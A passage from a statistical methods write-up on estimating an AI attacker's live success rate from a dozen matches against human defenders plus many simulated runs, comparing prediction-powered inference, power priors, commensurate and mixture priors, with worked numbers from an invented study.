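Using the same matches to choose λ and compute the estimate also introduces a bias. This bias is only about 0.01 in the invented study, according to the formula in *No Free Lunch*. A more serious problem is that the usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as known. Mani and colleagues prove that the variance this formula gives is never higher than the one for the live matches alone, even when the tuned estimate is less precise.

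Cross-fitting solves both problems. The evaluator would split the 12 matches into two groups of six, estimate λ from each group, apply it to the other group and average the two resulting estimates. The average is unbiased, but each λ is estimated from only six matches, so for bell-shaped data the correlation must exceed 0.50 for the simulated runs to reduce the variance. With a useless simulated defender, the variance would be 20% higher than with live matches alone.

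Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for the cross-fitted estimate that applies to any kind of data, including wins and losses. If the invented table described the whole pool exactly, the 12 matches with unlimited simulated runs would give about as precise an estimate as 15 live matches alone. Mani and colleagues suggest doing such calculations before the study. The evaluator would write down plausible values for the simulated success rate and for the live success rate after a simulated win and after a simulated loss, then calculate whether tuning, full weight or the live matches alone would give the lowest variance.

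### Intervals from a dozen pairs

There are several ways to turn these estimates into 95% intervals, and on the invented data they give very different results:

| Method | Interval for θ |
|---|---|
| Live matches alone, exact | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Full weight, normal approximation | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Tuned weight, normal approximation | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| Tuned weight, allowing for the estimated weight | 0.07 to 0.61 |
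| Full weight, valid at any sample size | 0 to 0.91 |
| Hedged with the live matches alone | 0.07 to 0.72 |

The normal approximation gives an interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes the estimate's error is roughly bell-shaped and the estimated variance is close to the true one. With 12 pairs, the rectifier's estimated variance depends on only three disagreements. If the invented table described the whole pool exactly, the full-weight interval would contain θ in about 89% of studies rather than the intended 95%.

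A more accurate simulated defender can make this problem worse. Suppose the program's result differs from the human teams' in only one scenario in ten, and in each of those the program loses and the humans win. In 28% of studies, the 12 pairs would contain no disagreement, so the estimated rectifier and its variance would both be zero. The interval would then be the simulated success rate plus or minus about 0.06, and it would almost always miss the true rate, which is 0.10 lower. Across all studies, the interval would contain θ about 73% of the time.

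The tuned interval looks the most precise in the table, but it treats λ, an estimated weight, as known. In a test on protein data with 20 measurements and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that intervals of this kind contained the true value 87% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Standard regression formulas can account for estimating λ by dividing the leftover variation by n − 2 instead of n and replacing 1.96 with 2.23. The interval is then about as wide as the exact one from the live matches alone. This correction still assumes normally distributed errors.

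More flexible corrections need more data. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested methods that fit a curve relating predicted scores to true outcomes. With 20 measured cases, one method, which fits a rising step function, had coverage between 81% and 87%. Predicting each case from a curve fitted without it raised coverage to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but widened the intervals and made the estimates less accurate.

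Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a method that guarantees coverage at any sample size. It divides the 5% allowance for error between an interval for the rectifier and an interval for the simulated average, then adds the intervals. The chance that either one misses its target is at most 5%. The evaluator might give 4.5% to the rectifier and 0.5% to the simulated average. Exact limits on how often the program and the people disagree, in each direction, give an interval from −0.62 to 0.23 for the rectifier. The interval for the simulated average runs from 0.52 to 0.68. Adding them, and replacing the negative lower limit with 0, gives an interval from 0 to 0.91 for the live success rate.

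That interval is valid but far wider than the exact interval from the live matches. The difference between two results can range from −1 to 1, but a single result only from 0 to 1. Guaranteed limits have to allow for the wider range, and 12 pairs are too few to narrow it.

Hedging limits the damage when the simulated runs are unhelpful. Badithela and colleagues, whose robot experiments are described below, compute the combined interval with three-quarters of the error allowance and an interval from the real trials alone with the remaining quarter, then report the overlap. In the invented study, the live-only interval runs from 0.07 to 0.72, and the combined interval is too wide to narrow it. The hedged interval is therefore 0.65 wide, compared with 0.55 for the exact interval with the full allowance. With a very good program and more matches, the combined interval would be the narrower one.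 Computing both at the full 95% and reporting whichever is narrower would be invalid, because the chance of a miss could then reach 10%.

### Robot trials with SureSim

The robot study by Badithela and colleagues is a useful test because its predictions come from simulated runs, as the evaluator's do. In most applications of prediction-powered inference, the model makes its prediction from the same photograph or protein that the scientists measure. A robot simulator instead needs a copy of the real scene, just as a simulated defender needs a copy of the scenario. The study's method, SureSim, combines the rectifier with confidence intervals that are valid at any sample size.

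This method puts all the results into one list, so it doesn't have to divide the error allowance. For a scene with no real trial, the entry is the simulated result. For a scene with a real trial, the entry is the simulated result plus the real-minus-simulated difference multiplied by (n + N)/n, which makes up for the scenes without a real trial. In the evaluator's study, the multiplier would be 312/12 = 26. The estimate is the average of the list.

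SureSim finds the interval by testing every possible value of the true average with a hypothetical bet that the value is wrong. It rules out a value if the gambler's stake grows by a set factor, which is 10 for the 90% intervals in the study. When the value is correct, the bet is fair and the stake has at most a 10% chance of growing that much, so the interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time.

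In the first experiment, the team had trained a robot arm only to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate, and tested it on about 120 other objects. With 60 paired objects and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the average interval width by 14.4%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The team then increased the number of objects in the real-only analysis until its interval was as narrow. This showed that simulation reduced the number of real objects needed by over 25%, as mentioned earlier. However, each object's real score was an average over five starting positions, so 60 objects required 300 physical trials. Averaging removed some of the luck that would affect a single live match.

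The second experiment is closer to the evaluator's design, because each real result came from one trial of one object in one position. Its correlation was 0.59, and SureSim reached nearly all of the 20% saving with about 500 additional simulations. Resampling the simulated results up to 50,000 times did not overcome the limit set by the 60 real trials.

The saving disappeared without the difficult starting position, because the robot's average score was then 0.983 and the real results barely varied. Their variance was 0.014, while the real-minus-simulated differences had a variance of 0.029, so giving the simulator full weight added more noise than it removed.

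The experiments also did not fully satisfy the condition that all cases come from one pool. The additional simulated objects came from a separate library, which the team filtered to match the real ones. In the experiment with a correlation of 0.59, the robot's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. If this gap reflects a difference between the two collections and not chance, it shifts the estimate by about 0.05, and the rectifier cannot correct that shift. An evaluator would face the same problem if she generated the additional scenarios automatically but picked the live ones from a hand-built set.

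To check coverage, the team treated one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation, which let them compare the intervals with a nearly exact answer. SureSim's intervals met their coverage target. The control variate method of Luo and colleagues treats the estimated variance as exact, and its intervals contained the true value less often as the team added simulated data. In tests on artificial data with 100 pairs, this drop occurred in the settings where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's.

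In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method with far fewer real trials. They tested two robot policies on a grasping task, with three sets of 20 paired trials for each. For one policy, success rates from the real trials alone ranged from 55% to 75% across the three sets, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, while the corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. One set with a real success rate of 55% gave a corrected estimate of 66%, close to the 65% from a much larger real sample.

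These gains are probably larger than is typical. Over the 60 pairs for that policy, the simulator and the real robot disagreed 19 times, and the correlation was only about 0.32. With 20 pairs and that correlation, the standard error should be about 10 percentage points even at the best weight. The other policy's correlation of about 0.48 also gives a standard error of about 10 points, but the reported standard deviation was 2.9. Three estimates are too few to measure how much a method's results vary, and these six may have fallen close together by chance.

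### The R² rule

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for how many measurements researchers need when they also have predictions. The predictions reduce the number needed by a fraction roughly equal to R², which for a single simulated defender is the square of the correlation between simulated and live results. A correlation of 0.60 therefore reduces the number of live matches needed by about 36%, and a correlation of 0.30 reduces it by only 9%.

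They also show that when estimating an average, no method can do better in large samples without information beyond the predictions. When both the predictions and the outcomes are wins or losses, a single well-chosen weight already reaches this limit. The evaluator therefore gains nothing from a more elaborate correction of the same simulated results, but she could gain from recording more about each run, such as how many machines the attacker took over.

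The rule assumes many more predictions than measurements. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the benefit of further predictions levelled off at about 10 to 20 per measurement, and the evaluator already has 25. One of their examples compared the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, using predictions with an R² of 0.98. But with only 500 further cells, the number that needed expert labels fell by 61%, from 785 to 306. In a blood pressure study with 2,000 further patients and an R² of 0.26, the number of measurements needed fell by 24%, from 187 to 142.

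A good predictor can still have a low R² if the outcome is rare. Chen and colleagues used a model that ranked a melanoma above a harmless skin lesion 83% of the time. Melanomas made up only 1.8% of the images, so R² was below 0.05 and the required number of biopsy-confirmed labels fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. The same would happen with an attacker that rarely beats people. In the invented data, the attacker beat the program in every scenario it won live and in three of the eight it lost live. If those proportions stayed the same but the live success rate fell from one in three to one in twenty, R² would fall from 0.36 to 0.08.

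The evaluator's sample is smaller than the rule was designed for. Chen and colleagues found that results visibly departed from their formulas with fewer than 20 labelled cases, and the approximation was weakest below about 25. For a very accurate yes-or-no predictor and 20 labelled cases, the formula overstated a study's chance of detecting an effect by about 10%. According to the rule, simulation would cut the live matches needed for a standard error of 0.10 from about 22 to about 14. But the rule is unreliable with so few matches, so 14 is better treated as a minimum.

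### Language models as judges

Researchers who evaluate language models must also choose between scarce human ratings and plentiful scores from an automatic judge. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this problem for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, where they could check their intervals against a large set of human ratings. Intervals based only on a language-model judge were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. Adding 20 to 200 human-rated texts through prediction-powered inference brought coverage close to 95%, with intervals still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

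The translation study aimed to compare systems, as an evaluator must when deciding which of two AI attackers is more dangerous. For such a comparison, the number of live matches saved depends on how well the gap between the attackers in simulated runs correlates with the gap in live matches. A program that predicts which scenarios are hard for everyone may correlate well with each attacker's live results but not help tell the attackers apart. In the study's data, comparisons were almost always more precise when both systems translated the same texts. Using different texts raised the average variance by between 11% and 167%, depending on the dataset.

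Gao and colleagues also found that the standard test, which relies on the normal approximation, can produce too many false positives in small samples. They propose a permutation test that avoids this approximation. The evaluator would compute the difference between the two attackers on each scenario, in both the live matches and the simulated runs, then repeatedly flip the signs of the differences for randomly chosen scenarios. If the attackers are equally good and their differences are symmetric, the flipped data are as likely as the real data. The p-value is the share of flipped data sets with a result at least as large as the real one. However, the permutation test was less likely to detect true differences, especially in small samples.

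Another approach models the judge's error rates directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. The basic idea goes back to a 1978 formula by Rogan and Gladen. For the evaluator, the simulated success rate is a mixture of the rate in scenarios that the attacker would win live and the rate in those that it would lose live:

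simulated rate = (true positive rate × θ) + (false positive rate × (1 − θ))

In the paired matches the true positive rate is 4/4 and the false positive rate is 3/8, so a simulated rate of 0.60 gives θ = (0.60 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.36. This is close to the other estimates, but it depends on a true positive rate based on four matches, whose exact 95% interval extends down to about 0.40.

The method becomes more useful if the error rates come from a larger earlier study, because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them from a dozen matches. But the rates must then be the same in the new study, whereas the rectifier measures the program's error anew in each study. That assumption is easier to defend for a judge, which rates the same translation that a person rated. A simulated defender plays a different match from the human team, and on the Swedish range, the programs' performance relative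 to people changed with the attacker.

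## Power priors and priors that adapt to disagreement

Control variates and the rectifier both need paired matches, which an evaluator may not have. Her live matches might come from an exercise like Standoff, whose scenarios she cannot rerun against a simulated defender. She then has two separate sets of results and a rough idea of how much they might differ. Bayesian methods let her combine them by deciding how many live matches the simulated runs should count as.

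### The power prior

Medical statisticians developed the standard way of doing this for trials that follow earlier, similar trials. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, start from the likelihood, which is the probability of the earlier results for each possible value of the unknown quantity. If the attacker's success rate is θ, the probability of a particular sequence of 180 wins and 120 losses is θ^180 × (1 − θ)^120. They raise the likelihood to a power a0 between 0 and 1, the discount, and multiply it by an initial prior, which describes what the evaluator would believe without the simulated runs:

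power prior ∝ (likelihood of the simulated results)^a0 × initial prior

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". At a0 = 0 she ignores the simulated runs, and at a0 = 1 she treats each one as a live match. ("Power" here means the exponent and has nothing to do with the power of a test.)

For wins and losses, the result is a Beta distribution. Beta(p, q) is a distribution over success rates that behaves like a record of p wins and q losses, with an average of p/(p + q). Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that it treats all success rates as equally plausible. If the evaluator starts from a flat prior and adds the 300 unpaired simulated runs and then the live matches, she gets

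power prior = Beta(1 + 180a0, 1 + 120a0)

posterior = Beta(5 + 180a0, 9 + 120a0)

posterior mean = (5 + 180a0)/(14 + 300a0)

The discounted runs count as m = a0 × 300 borrowed matches. The table shows how the answer depends on a0. Its last column uses the threshold from the earlier example, where a live success rate of 0.50 or more counts as dangerous.

| Discount a0 | Borrowed matches | Estimated live success rate | 95% interval | Probability that θ is at least 0.50 |
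|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.64 | above 0.99 |

The top row gives 0.36 instead of 0.33 because the flat prior acts like one extra win and one extra loss.

Even with a discount of 0.1, which removes nine-tenths of the simulated evidence, 300 simulated runs count as 30 matches, and the evaluator has only 12 live ones. The estimate therefore lands much closer to the simulated rate of 0.60 than to the live rate of 0.33. This changes the conclusion, because the attacker is now more likely than not to be over the threshold.

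The discount a0 also can't be interpreted without the number of simulated runs. If the evaluator had run the simulated defender 3,000 times, won at the same rate and kept a0 at 0.1, she would be borrowing 300 matches and her estimate would be 0.59. Reporting the number of borrowed matches avoids this confusion. With her actual 300 runs, she borrows no more matches than she has played live only if a0 is at most 0.04. The best weight for a gap of 0.25, 3.6 matches, corresponds to a0 = 0.012.

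### A ceiling on borrowing

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best discount. He measures a prior by how well it predicts the new data, with a heavy penalty for treating what actually happens as very unlikely. For a single success rate, the best number of borrowed matches m satisfies

1/m = 1/N + 2D

Here N is the number of simulated runs and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a simulated success rate of 0.60,

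D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/θ) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − θ))

If the two rates are equal, D is zero and she should count every simulated run in full. Otherwise, m cannot exceed 1/(2D), however many runs she adds. With a live rate of one in three, D is 0.148, so the best m is 3.3 matches with 300 runs and 3.4 with unlimited runs, close to the 3.6 that minimises the mean squared error.

The formula also gives a reason to discount all the runs instead of keeping a few at full weight. Three simulated runs could easily produce no wins or three. Three hundred runs discounted to the weight of three still put the prior's centre very near 0.60, so luck in the simulated results matters less.

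Reznik checked his formula against exact calculations for win-or-loss data, and the best discounts agreed to within 2% to 11%. He also shows that overshooting the best discount by a factor of two costs little, so a rough estimate of D is enough. Unfortunately, 12 matches do not provide even a rough estimate. The exact interval for the live rate runs from 0.10 to 0.65, and the best number of borrowed matches varies enormously within it:

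| True live success rate | Best number of borrowed matches from 300 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 23 |
| 0.55 | 74 |

### Learning the discount from the data

The evaluator could estimate a0 from the live results by giving it a prior and updating it along with θ using Bayes' rule. Ibrahim and Chen also proposed this version, which multiplies the power prior by a prior for a0.

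Their version omits the normalising constant, which for each a0 divides the discounted likelihood by its total over θ, so that the prior for θ is a probability distribution. That total depends heavily on a0. The probability of any particular sequence of 300 wins and losses is tiny, about 10^−88 at θ = 0.60, and raising it to a smaller power makes it larger. Without the constant, smaller values of a0 therefore look better for reasons unrelated to whether the live and simulated results agree.

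In the invented study, a uniform prior on a0 (every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible) with no normalising constant gives an average a0 of about 0.004, or roughly one borrowed match. Even if the attacker had won 7 live matches instead of 4, which is almost exactly the simulated rate, the average would be only about 0.005. The result also depends on how she records the data. Recording the total of 180 wins instead of the order in which they came multiplies the likelihood by the number of possible orders. That factor doesn't depend on θ, but it raises the average a0 to about 0.13, or some 40 borrowed matches.

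Ibrahim and Chen's own example shows a similar pull towards zero. They analysed an AIDS trial with 183 patients, using an earlier trial of 823 patients as historical data. A prior for a0 centred on 0.50 gave a posterior average of 0.02, and one centred on 0.98 gave 0.26. They recommended trying several priors, including some that give the historical data little weight and some that give it a lot.

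Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, showed that this way of estimating a0 is inappropriate and suggested a modified version, the normalized power prior. According to Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, leaving out the normalizing constant breaks the likelihood principle, the rule that constant factors in the likelihood should not affect conclusions. It also means that a prior for a0 that looks neutral may not be.

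The correction is easy to apply to wins and losses. For each a0, the evaluator calculates the probability of 4 live wins in 12 under the prior with that discount, which is 8.7% at a0 = 0.01, 6.0% at 0.1 and 4.4% at 1. The live matches therefore favour almost no borrowing over full borrowing by only two to one, even though the live and simulated rates are 0.27 apart. With a uniform prior on a0, the average a0 falls from 0.50 to 0.46, and the estimated live success rate is 0.56. She borrows about 140 simulated matches on average.

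With 7 live wins instead of 4, the average a0 would have been 0.52, so a large disagreement and an almost perfect agreement lead to nearly the same discount. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that this problem persists in large samples. Even if two data sets agree perfectly and both are infinitely large, a uniform prior on a0 only becomes a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, with an average of 0.60. In their example, two trials of the same drug, each with over 500 patients, had estimated risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior for a0 hardly differed from the uniform prior.

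They suggest this is because the discount describes how much results vary between data sets, and the evaluator has only two. Adding runs to either one makes the estimate of its success rate more precise but still leaves her with a single comparison. To learn how much simulated results typically differ from live ones, she would need several studies that each include both.

According to *ANPP* (2024), when the two rates differ, the distribution of a0 shrinks to zero as the data sets grow. Reznik does not think this is a flaw, because the best a0 also goes to zero as the number of simulated runs rises, while the best number of borrowed matches levels off at its maximum. He does regard the failure to reach a0 = 1 under perfect agreement as a real loss.

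Another option is to use the single a0 that makes the live results most probable, a method known as empirical Bayes. With 4 live wins, a0 is about 0.01 and the estimate is 0.40. With 6 live wins, a0 is 1 and the estimate is 0.60. Two extra wins therefore raise the number of borrowed matches from about 3 to 300, similar to the jump caused by one win in the test-then-pool example.

### Stating the gap directly

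An evaluator may find it easier to think about the simulation gap than about an exponent. Suppose she gives the gap a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, as she did when modelling the discrepancy in the paired matches, with standard deviation g. The variance of one simulated result is 0.24, so the average of 300 has a variance of 0.0008, and the gap adds g². Her prior for the live rate then contains about as much information as

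m = 0.24/(0.0008 + g²)

live matches. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, established the formal link between discounting and models of this kind. For bell-shaped data it is exact, so every value of g has a matching discount:

| Typical size of the gap (g) | Equivalent a0 | Borrowed matches | Estimated live success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
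| 0.05 | 0.24 | 73 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.074 | 22 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 5.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.009 | 2.6 | 0.40 |

A discount of 0.1 therefore amounts to believing that the simulated rate is usually within 0.085 of the live one, so it is appropriate only if the evaluator holds that belief.

This is the idea behind the commensurate prior, which centres the live rate on the simulated rate and treats the typical gap g as unknown. Papers usually express the gap as a precision, τ = 1/g², so a large τ means heavy borrowing from the simulated runs. The version in Chen and colleagues' review combines two assumptions about τ. One puts τ close to 200, so the two sources nearly agree, and the other puts it mostly below 3, so they may differ a lot. In a model of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning), these values of τ correspond to typical gaps of about 0.07 and at least 0.58. Near a success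 rate of 0.60, those are gaps of about 0.02 and at least 0.14 in the success rate.

The 12 live matches then shift the balance between the two opinions very little. If the evaluator considers g = 0.05 and g = 0.30 equally likely beforehand, the observed difference of 0.27 favours the larger value by only about 1.7 to 1. Her estimate of the live success rate is then about 0.45, roughly halfway between the estimates she would get from either opinion alone.

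### Several simulated defenders

A hierarchical model gives each data source its own success rate and assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution. The spread of that distribution, the between-source variance, controls how much each source's estimate draws on data from the others. When the spread is small, the model pulls the estimates close together, and when it is large, each estimate depends mostly on its own source's data. In medicine, the sources are usually earlier trials. The model's prediction for a new trial, before any of its results are in, is called the meta-analytic predictive prior, and researchers can publish it in advance.

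An evaluator could use several simulated defenders as sources. If an attacker beats a script in 70% of runs, a trained policy in 60% and a language-model defender in 50%, the standard deviation of these rates is 0.10. If the human teams' rate were a fourth draw from the same distribution, it would typically fall within about 0.115 of the average, and the three programs together would provide as much information as about 18 live matches. Three rates give a poor estimate of the spread, so a careful analysis would borrow less from the simulations.

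The more serious problem is the assumption that human teams are a fourth draw. Programs can share traits that people lack. For example, all three programs on the Swedish range disrupted working machines far more than the human operators did. If simulated defenders share a bias, comparing them with each other cannot reveal it, and a small spread among them would make the evaluator borrow heavily from a biased source.

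Earlier matches against human teams would be much better sources. If she had both simulated and live success rates for three older AI attackers, she could model the gap between the two rates for each attacker and predict the gap for a new one. She would still have to assume that the gap behaves similarly across attackers, but she would have some evidence about how much it varies.

The *latent exchangeability prior*, which Chen and colleagues also review, discounts individual results instead of whole data sets. It assumes that only some of the outside results come from the same process as the new ones, and it estimates what proportion do. This could suit an evaluator whose program resembles human teams only on small networks. However, she would need to record features of each scenario, because wins and losses alone don't show which runs are relevant. The review also cites simulations in which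 the gains vanished as the number of irrelevant results grew.

### Robust mixtures

A robust mixture prior is a weighted combination of an informative prior and a vague one. If the live results look implausible under the informative prior, its weight falls and the vague prior's weight rises.

The evaluator might discount her 300 runs to 30 matches, which gives Beta(18, 12), and make the other half of the prior flat. The updated weights depend on how well each half predicted the live result. Under Beta(18, 12), the probability of exactly 4 wins in 12 is 0.057. Under the flat prior, all 13 possible totals from 0 to 12 are equally likely, so the probability is 1/13, or 0.077. The informative half keeps a weight of

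0.057/(0.057 + 0.077) = 0.43

The informative half alone would give an estimate of 22/42, or 0.52, and the flat half alone would give 5/14, or 0.36. Their weighted average is 0.43.

So a disagreement of 0.27 between the two rates lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.43. The flat half spreads its bets so widely that it predicts no particular result well, and an informative half that is quite wrong can do nearly as well. The weight falls quickly once the disagreement is larger:

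| Live wins in 12 | Weight left on the informative half | Estimated live success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The mixture protects the evaluator from extreme disagreements, but she would have noticed those anyway. With 4 live wins, it moves the estimate 0.07 towards the simulated rate without making it more precise. The 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.65, no narrower than the 0.14 to 0.61 from the flat prior alone.

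The choice of the vague half matters as much as the weight. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) notes that the outside data determine the informative half, while the analyst chooses the vague half's centre, spread, shape and weight. A common choice is a prior with as much information as one observation. A vaguer prior is less safe, though it seems safer, because it can shift weight to the informative half. For example, if the evaluator replaces the flat half with Beta(0.01, 0.01), which is worth a fiftieth of a match, the new prior puts nearly all its probability on success rates close to 0 or 1. The probability of 4 wins in 12 under that prior is only 0.002, so the informative half's weight rises to 0.97 and the estimate to 0.52.

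Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show how severe it can be in a simulated trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and outside data worth another 100 controls. When the two halves of the prior started with equal weights and the vague half was almost infinitely wide, the informative half ended up with all the weight, however strongly the new controls contradicted it. The false-positive rate rose from nearly 0 to 1 as the mismatch between the old and new controls grew in the harmful direction.

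Their solution is to choose the weight and the width together. A very wide vague component works well if the informative component starts with a correspondingly small weight. In the invented study, the informative component has a weight of 43% after the live matches whether it starts at 2.3% alongside Beta(0.01, 0.01) or at 50% alongside the flat prior. A reader therefore cannot judge how cautious a statement such as "we gave the simulated data a weight of one half" is without knowing the other component of the mixture.

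### Error rates in simulation studies

*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of these methods and compares 14 of them. It bases simulated trials on six real treatments, most of which had earlier trials in adults and a smaller later one in children. The simulations varied the size of the new trial and how far its true effect was from the earlier estimate. The intended false-positive rate was 2.5%, where a false positive meant finding a benefit in the new population when there was none. When the new population gets no benefit, the earlier evidence is misleading, as simulated-defender runs would be if their results differed greatly from those of human matches.

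The table gives results for some of the methods. The false-positive rates are ranges over each method's settings. The error columns show the median mean squared error divided by that of the new trial alone, so values below 1 mean that borrowing reduced the error.

| Method | False-positive rate | Error if the effects match | Error if there is no new effect | Coverage if there is no new effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
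| No borrowing | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full pooling | 96% | 0.08 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Power prior, fixed discount | 2.5% to 96% | 0.20 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Normalized power prior | 10% to 36% | 0.23 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Empirical Bayes power prior | 20% | 0.36 | 1.22 | 78% |
| Robust mixture | 2.5% to 96% | 0.27 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Commensurate prior | 2.8% to 21% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 94% |

The methods that gained most when the earlier evidence was right lost most when it was wrong. Commensurate priors did almost no harm when it was wrong, but they also gained much less when it was right. Their error depended on the prior for τ. Compared with using the new trial alone, it was never more than 8% higher with the most cautious priors, but it was about 2.5 times as large with a very vague one.

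Priors that adapt to disagreement did not clearly beat a fixed discount when Fauvel and colleagues compared methods with similar false-positive rates. The fixed power prior and the commensurate priors were among the most accurate. Methods that used a test or a single estimate of the conflict to decide how much to borrow did worse, because they borrowed a lot in some trials and nothing in others. A steady discount with the same average borrowing gave a lower error. Borrowing also produced almost no real gain in power, as the proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues predicts. In 93.6% of comparisons, power was within one percentage point of that of an ordinary test of the new data with the same false-positive rate.

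For most methods, borrowing reduced the error only if the gap was smaller than about 1.5 standard errors of the new trial's estimate. For commensurate priors, the limit was about 2.2 standard errors. With 12 live matches, these limits are gaps of about 0.20 and 0.30, so the invented study's estimated gap of 0.25 lies between them.

The recommended settings are harder to transfer to the evaluator's study. Fauvel and colleagues suggest a fixed discount of at most 0.25, but their new trials had at least a sixth as many participants as the earlier ones. The evaluator has one live match for every 25 unpaired simulated runs, and a discount of 0.25 would let her borrow the equivalent of 75 live matches. Their advice to favour methods that borrow the equivalent of fewer participants than the new trial has is more useful, since it would keep her borrowing below her 12 live matches.

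One of their preferred priors for τ has a similar problem. It puts τ at about 3.4 in a typical case. With that prior, the evaluator borrows less than one match if she applies it to the difference between two success rates, but about 13 matches if she applies it to the difference in log-odds. When Fauvel and colleagues analysed one of their examples on both scales, methods whose settings depend on the scale changed markedly.

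Other recent simulations also found that borrowing raises the false-positive rate. *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* examined basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once. In two of the five disease groups, raising some of the mixture weights from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the highest false-positive rate from about 12% to 22% and lowered average power from 86% to 84%. *Dual-Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* found that the average chance of winning early approval for an effective drug rose from about 43% without borrowing to up to 65% with mixture weights of 0.9, but the false-positive rate rose as well.

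### Where these priors earn their place

The strongest reason to use these priors is that they need no paired matches. They also make the evaluator state her assumption about the gap as a number that other people can dispute. A reader who expects a typical gap of 0.10 instead of 0.30 can see in the table that the estimate moves from 0.40 to 0.51. The paired methods have no comparable way to include prior knowledge, which is sometimes substantial. For example, experienced defenders who have watched the program play might know that it misses attacks any human team would catch.

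Medicine has some precedent for asking experts to set the borrowing weight. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of published trials, describes an HIV trial in children for which 13 experienced paediatricians set the weight in advance. But of the 12 trials that used a fixed discount, only four had a published explanation of how it was chosen. Other weights in the review include 0.3 and 0.75. Without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether a weight was chosen carefully or for convenience, and the estimate may depend more on the weight than on the new data.

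If the evaluator has paired matches, these priors ignore the pairing. The power prior uses only the totals, 4 wins in 12 and 180 in 300, so it would give the same answer if all four live wins had come in scenarios that the attacker lost in simulation. Even if she knew the size of the gap and chose the best possible discount, her typical error would be about 0.120. The control variate estimate has a typical error of about 0.116, after allowing for the estimated weight. It requires no assumption about the gap, but the 0.116 figure assumes that the true correlation is 0.60. If the correlation is much lower, the control variate gains nothing, but a discount that assumes too small a gap can do much more harm.

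The harm is greatest when the simulated defender is too strong. Suppose the evaluator uses the tougher program from the earlier example, which the attacker beats in only a quarter of runs. She again discounts the runs to 30 matches, mixes them equally with a flat prior, and clears the model if the probability that θ is at least 0.50 is below 5%. With the flat prior alone, she could clear it if the attacker won at most 3 of the 12 live matches. With the mixture, she could clear it after 4 wins, because that result fits the simulated runs fairly well and raises the informative half's weight from 0.5 to 0.69. If human teams really lose half their matches, her chance of wrongly clearing the model rises from 7% to 19%. The mixture discounts the simulated results only when the live ones contradict them, and a dangerous attacker can easily win only 4 of 12 matches by chance.

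## Errors that a few live matches do not correct

Paired matches let the evaluator remove a simulation gap of any size without guessing it beforehand, but only if she collects her data in the right way. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly describes simulated participants in social science experiments as unreliable substitutes for people that can, under certain design conditions, make an estimate more precise without biasing it. If the evaluator breaks such a condition, her estimate can be off by more than its standard error, and 12 live matches will rarely reveal the problem.

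### Live scenarios chosen for convenience

Suppose half the scenarios in the pool use small networks and half use large ones. The attacker beats the simulated defender 60% of the time on both. Against human teams it wins 50% of the time on small networks and 20% on large ones, so θ is 0.35 and the simulation gap is 0.25. Small networks are quicker to set up, so the evaluator plays all 12 live matches on them. Her rectifier then averages −0.10 instead of −0.25, and her estimate averages 0.50 instead of 0.35.

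More simulated runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. To see where the error comes from, let D(s) be the live result minus the simulated result on scenario s, and let π(s) be the chance that she plays s live. The rectifier counts each scenario in proportion to π, so its long-run value is E[πD]/E[π], while the correct value is E[D]. The difference is

error = Cov(π, D) / E[π]

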